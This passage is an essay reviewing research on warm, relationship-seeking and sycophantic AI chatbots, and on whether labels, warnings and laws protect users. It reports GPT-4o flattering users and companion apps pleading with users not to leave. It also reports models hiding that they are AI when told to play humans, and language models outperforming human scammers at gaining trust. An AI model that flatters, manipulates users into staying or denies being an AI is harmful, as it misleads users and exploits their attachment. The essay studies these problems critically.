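OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional content in over three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. Most of the sampled users turned to ChatGPT for fairly neutral or practical purposes, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Even among the heaviest users of its voice mode, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

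Very heavy users were also more likely to report signs of dependence. A chatbot could cause that by drawing people in, but people who are already lonely or distressed might also talk to it more.

In the second study, a randomized trial titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This result is also correlational, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers randomized only the topic and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice.

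At equal amounts of use, people who had the engaging voice were less dependent than people who used text. But the engaging voice itself led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so adjusting for use can distort the comparison. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

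A newer, longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. But heavier users tended to remain so, and people who were heavy users a year later had slightly lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people.

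The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured wellbeing and chatbot use. A person whose friends had moved away could have become unhappy first and then turned to Character.AI, and the data would look much the same. The links were also weak. People who used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and this was linked in turn to wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

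### Turning the warmth up and down

To find out what warmth causes, researchers have to assign it at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing personality, simulating emotion and taking a personal interest in the user. They could then shift the model's activity h along it:

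h′ = h + λv

A λ of 1 was the most sociable setting tested, −1 made the model cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above zero) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero).

| Rating (0–100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
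| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

After a month, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points more, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Warmth therefore caused some attachment but no measurable lasting benefit or harm. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little to produce either, and the participants were from the general population rather than people in distress.

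In the first conversation, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. This supports OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o. A company that trains a model on reactions to single replies will tend to overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run.

People liked moderate warmth best, with a peak at a λ of about 0.5 on Kirk and colleagues' scale, and found the most effusive model less appealing. Yu and Rau's experiment with five degrees of support had a similar result. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 had a λ of 0.28, so companies could make their models somewhat warmer and increase attachment before users started to object.

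The researchers were most concerned about the 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency, though it is not a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that a relationship-seeking model produces one additional such person for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. "Wanting" here means sadness when conversations end. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

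### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a criminal builds a relationship online to take the victim's money. The warmth is false and the motive is clear, so these scams are an extreme case of the harm a language model's warmth could do if someone misused it.

In 2025 Gilad Gressel, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues compared a language model with human operators in a week of text conversations with volunteers who didn't know which was which. The volunteers trusted the model more, and 46% complied with it, compared with 18% with the human operators. The volunteers had no savings at stake, so these percentages don't predict how many people would lose money to such a system. But the results suggest that a criminal could replace people with software without losing victims' trust.

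A suspicious victim could ask whether she is talking to an AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, tested how conversational systems answer this question. Most systems often disclosed that they were AI under ordinary instructions, but they did so much less when told to play a human character, and operators could suppress the disclosure almost entirely. A scammer's system would therefore claim to be human, as would a human scammer or an honest human admirer, so the answer "I'm human" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not reassure anyone.

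Victims of a romance scam do not always lose their attachment when they learn the truth. Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan interviewed victims of human scammers for a 2016 paper, and most found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Some could not accept that they had been scammed, or could not separate the invented partner from the criminal, which left them vulnerable to a second fraud.

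Interviews like these include only people who eventually found out they had been deceived. Victims' accounts of what first made them suspicious would also need some caution, because an oddity they ignored at the time can look like an obvious warning afterwards.

### Whether anyone intends it

Romance scammers mean to deceive, but OpenAI does not appear to have planned GPT-4o's flattery. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

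Many of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied disagreed and saw the flattery as a business decision to keep people engaged and subscribed. One pointed to what was said to be GPT-4o's earlier system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the text is authentic, somebody chose to make the model adapt to its users. But matching a user's tone is different from praising their bad ideas, and the company may not have expected one to lead to the other.

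A company can also end up with a manipulative system without designing one. Suppose the makers of a companion app test ten versions and keep the one whose users stay longest. A version that protests when people leave may win for that reason, even if nobody at the company has read the protests. The company then profits from users' politeness and curiosity just as it would if it had written the protests itself.

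De Freitas and his co-authors do not know whether the farewells they recorded arose in this way, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of training. On three of the apps they talked to popular characters chosen at random, some of which may be possessive because they were written for people who enjoy such stories. Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion can let people leave, but one example isn't enough to establish why the other five apps behaved differently.

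A company's actions after it learns of a problem are probably better evidence of its intentions. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease, then withdrew it within days when the problem became clear. Makers of companion apps have been able to read about their apps' farewell messages since 2025. If a company has kept the pleas to stay because they lengthen conversations, its app's warmth is now manipulative in the sense used here, regardless of how it began. Repeating the audit on the same apps would show which have changed.

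### Warmth that people want

Users of companion apps could reply that they know what they are talking to and like it anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know their chatbot is an AI, but that knowing this doesn't stop people from responding to it emotionally. People can cry at a film without believing the characters are real, and nobody would say the film had deceived them.

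There is also evidence that AI companions comfort people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, college students assigned a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than those without one. But in a third, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

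Comfort and harm can also occur together. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues in which companion users said they felt emotionally validated and could practise social situations. But several signs of distress increased in their social media posts compared with those of similar people.

These benefits show that artificial warmth is not always a trick. If a lonely man wants a kind voice in the evening, knows it is software and feels better afterwards, nobody is steering him in a way he would object to. But his consent to the kindness doesn't cover everything else the app does. He might be glad that it asks about his day but still object when it begs him not to go to bed, especially if he knew the company earned more when he stayed up.

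Using the product may also change what a user wants. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model increased people's desire for future AI companionship and made them slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious (by about five points out of 100). So a long-term user who says she wants the warmth may be right, but her answer is partly a result of having had it. It would be more informative to ask people before they start what they would object to, and then check whether the system does it.

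## Tests of remedies: labels, training and rules

If people can't rely on tone or wording to judge a machine's warmth, a simple remedy is to tell them that it is a machine. Several laws now require this disclosure in some situations. Researchers have tested the effects of labeling a voice, message or chatbot as AI, training listeners, and warning users about flattery.

### Labels on voices

In their second study, Fan and Liu told 26 people that all the voices were human and 27 others that all were AI-generated. Both groups actually heard a mixture of human and synthetic clips. Each clip was part of a short scenario, such as a speaker commenting on a project, giving personal advice or asking for a donation.

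People who thought the speaker was human trusted it more, by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, and felt more empathy, by 1.25 points. They were also more inclined to follow its advice, by about 15 points out of 100. The label affected trust most when the voice was angry (a Cohen's d of 1.37) and least when it was happy (0.57). If that pattern is real, an AI label does least to make people wary of the friendliest voices, but 53 people are too few to be sure.

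A listener can trust a voice less without judging it more accurately. Each person in this experiment got the same label for every clip, so the label couldn't help her tell one speaker from another. It should shift her criterion (how readily she doubts a speaker) and leave her discriminability (d′) unchanged. The listener in the first worked example catches 66% of insincere compliments and wrongly doubts 34% of sincere ones. If a label made her readier to doubt by half a standard deviation, she would catch 82% of the insincere compliments and wrongly doubt 53% of the sincere ones, and her d′ would still be about 0.8.

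Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them.

A label that lowers users' trust in general does no harm if the system praises everything, but if the system praises only what deserves it, the label leads users to disregard some useful advice.

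### Labels that may be false

Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *The label effect in speech perception*, asked 200 people to rate excerpts from novels, read by human speakers or by voice clones. Some recordings had accurate labels and others had deliberately wrong ones. Listeners preferred the human voices, but they also preferred recordings labelled "human", whether the voice was human or cloned. They rated synthetic voices labelled "human" above human voices labelled "AI". Because the recordings were readings from novels and did not express warmth towards the listener, the experiment shows how much people liked the voices, not whether they thought the speakers were sincere.

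Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tested a different kind of label in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*. They asked 47 American listeners to mark any parts of 20 recordings that sounded synthetic. On about half the trials, chosen at random, they labelled the recording as coming from "a verified source". The label had no significant main effect on how much synthetic speech the listeners found or how they rated the quality of the voices.

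Accurate labels could still help. The label in this test had no connection with whether a recording was real, so listeners were right to ignore it. "Verified" also doesn't mean "human", since a bank could verify a message it had generated with a synthetic voice. And these listeners were already searching for fakes, which may have limited how much the label could change their suspicion. Fan and Liu's participants weren't asked to find fakes and were only told who was supposed to be speaking.

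### Labels on sympathy

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested labels on written sympathy in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a situation of their own and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a true or false label saying which. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human ones, but they felt less heard if they thought a reply came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two kinds of reply did equally well when both had accurate labels. The AI's better writing seems to have roughly made up for the effect of its label.

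Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used only AI-generated replies in the nine studies, with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants found replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feelings and care, perhaps because people accept that software can describe their problem well but doubt that it shares their feelings. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply also found it less empathic, even though nobody had told them this.

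Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies with 272 people and a different language model. Participants rated the reply's empathy at about 9.2 out of 10 on average if they thought a person had written it, and 8.5 if they thought an AI had. The effect was somewhat larger than in the original (a d of 0.47 against 0.34), but ratings were still high when people believed the reply came from an AI.

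In these two sets of experiments, the AI label was the accurate one. People who thought a stranger had spent a minute writing to them were mistaken, and they rated the replies higher partly in response to care that nobody had given. The AI label corrected that mistake but did not help anyone judge whether the reply was good advice.

People can also feel close to a partner they know is artificial. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real people or from six fictional students generated by a language model. When participants thought they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the fictional students than to the real people, apparently because the fictional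 students' answers contained more personal information. When participants knew the partner was an AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still felt some closeness.

Raveendhran and Foulk found that believing support comes from an AI can comfort people. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people who had experienced, or imagined, small slights such as a rude remark. Participants were less afraid of being judged when the support came from an AI, and they felt better afterwards. The researchers measured this immediately after the conversation, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

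This complicates the case for using labels to protect users. A user who relaxes because no person is judging her may tell the system more than she would tell a stranger. She learns from the label that she is talking to software, but not what the operator earns from the conversation or does with what she writes.

Labels may matter more when people decide whom to turn to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose repeatedly between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. Participants chose human replies more often but rated the AI ones higher. Because every choice was labelled, the experiment can't show how people would have chosen without labels.

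Fan and Liu suggest that a softer label, such as "AI-assisted", might inform people without making them so distrustful. An experiment reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* casts doubt on this. Participants rated medical advice as less empathic and less reliable if they thought an AI had written it, and their ratings were no better if they thought a human had worked with an AI.

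### Trust and influence

An AI label can change what people think of a speaker without changing how much the speaker persuades them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which AI-written messages about public policies moved people's support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it, but the AI-label group was persuaded only about one point less than the human-label group, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval extends to a reduction of about three points.

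That is much less than the 15-point difference in willingness to follow advice that Fan and Liu found. The small size of their study may have exaggerated the effect. What the speaker wants may also matter. People considering a donation or personal advice have more reason to care who is speaking than people reading a policy argument, which they can weigh without knowing who wrote it.

A label might weaken flattery more than it weakens an argument, because flattery gives people less to weigh. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation.

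The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. The table shows differences from the unlabelled group in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

| Outcome | Plain AI banner | Flattery warning | Warning with harms |
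|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

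The warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or whether they were willing to make amends. The warnings also didn't make people feel less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which a warning doesn't change. Another possibility is that people accept that chatbots flatter others but think their own case is different.

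The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. Only two of the six confidence intervals in the last two rows clearly exclude a benefit of that size, and both are for willingness to repair the conflict. The warnings could have reduced people's sense of being in the right nearly as much as they reduced trust, and the experiment would not have reliably detected it.

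Even the largest benefit within those intervals would probably be modest. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more in the right about a real conflict when the chatbot affirmed them than when it criticised them, by about one point on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation of these ratings is about 1.5 points, a warning with the most favourable result in the table would remove only 0.3 points of that difference, so the chatbot's behaviour seems to matter more than the warning.

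Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend changing the model, for instance by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side. They did not test these changes. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, most of the benefit of an ordinary chatbot's advice disappeared when the chatbot became more sycophantic. This is some evidence that reducing sycophancy can improve decisions even without a warning to users.

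### Telling users when a reply adapts

Sun and Wang propose that chatbots should reveal when they adapt to the user, although they did not test this. Unlike a permanent banner, such a notice would appear only on adapted replies, so it could help users distinguish them from other replies.

Suppose three in ten of a chatbot's replies lean toward the user's opinion more than the facts warrant. If a banner appears on every reply, each one still has a 30% chance of being slanted. If a notice instead appears on 80% of the slanted replies and 10% of the others, a reply with the notice has a 77% chance of being slanted, and a reply without it has a 9% chance. The notice would help users tell slanted replies from the others, as well as changing how suspicious they are.

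A developer could produce such a notice by having the system answer the same question without the user's opinion and comparing the two answers. The Reddit users who asked a question again with a different slant did something similar by hand. An experiment on these notices would need to measure decisions as well as trust, since the results for banners suggest that users could notice the slant and still follow the answer.

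### Training listeners

Listeners who can recognize synthetic speech don't need a label to know that a voice is artificial. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. Half of them first heard five clips identified as fake. This raised their accuracy, weighted by their confidence in each answer, by 3.84 percentage points. Replaying clips more often was not associated with better results, and people did not improve over 20 trials.

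Five examples are very little training, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. In other studies that Mai and colleagues cite, people did better when an automated detector gave them feedback. But part of any apparent improvement can be a change in bias. In an earlier experiment with images, seeing examples of fake faces helped people catch more fakes but also led them to call more real faces fake.

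A direct comparison helped much more than the examples. People judged 70% of clips correctly when they heard them one at a time, but 86% when they heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked the fake. Choosing between two clips is easier, and the standard signal detection formula predicts that this alone would raise accuracy to about 78%. The rest of the gain presumably came from hearing what the real speaker sounded like. Someone who gets an alarming call in what sounds like her sister's voice usually can't make that comparison, but she can hang up and call her sister back.

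The speech in this experiment came from an older system, so a clue that people learned from its voices might not work on newer systems. Training to recognize synthetic speech also wouldn't teach anyone to tell whether a compliment is sincere. To teach that, researchers could have people judge sincere and insincere compliments, tell them after each one whether they were right, and then test them on new speakers. Scoring the test by d′ would show whether they had learned to hear the difference or had only become more suspicious.

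General lessons about AI may not be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have used disclosure rules, which require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and rules that restrict what the AI may do to them. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) and the draft measures on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. The final wording of the Chinese measures may differ from the draft.

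| Rule | On disclosure | On manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | Nothing | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (applies since August 2026) | Systems must let people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Nothing |
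| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Operators must give notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, and remind known minors at least every three hours | No general ban |
| China's draft measures | Providers must tell users that they are interacting with an AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use | Bans emotional manipulation that harms users, and forbids companion services to obstruct users who want to leave |

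The plain banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested resembles the notice that SB 243 requires, and it had no detectable effect on any outcome. That isn't surprising, because the participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Fan and Liu's listeners, by contrast, needed the label to know who was speaking, and it greatly affected their trust. Disclosure rules are therefore more likely to matter for phone calls and messages that people could mistake for human ones than for companion apps, whose users nearly all know they are talking to an AI.

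A disclosure rule also has to govern what the system itself says, because a banner doesn't help on a phone call and an operator can leave it out. Gausen and colleagues argue that models should identify themselves whenever someone sincerely asks whether they are human, but they note that existing laws give limited guidance on what reliable disclosure means in a live conversation. Even when they added an instruction to always disclose, the model did so less than 25% of the time if other instructions told it to hide that it was an AI. The models they tested are now old, and criminals would ignore a disclosure law.

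SB 243 requires operators to do more than give notices, such as having a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. But legislators removed an earlier provision that would have come closer to addressing manipulative warmth, which was against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York Senate bill that more directly prohibits companion apps from using features defined in the bill as unsafe for minors.

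Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, but its threshold of significant harm is high. A chatbot that keeps someone talking for another 82 seconds by promising one more thing probably doesn't meet it. Flattery that makes people less willing to apologize might seriously damage some relationships, but the damage would be hard to prove in a single case. The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. But it also uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", so it is debatable whether it covers a companion app that learned to plead with users because pleading kept them online.

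China's draft rule on leaving is narrower and easier to check. It would require a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Researchers could test compliance by repeating the audit by De Freitas and colleagues before and after a rule takes effect. If manipulative farewells became rarer only where the rule applied, that would be good evidence that it had worked. Excessive praise would be harder to regulate this way, because an inspector would first need to decide how much praise each poem deserved.
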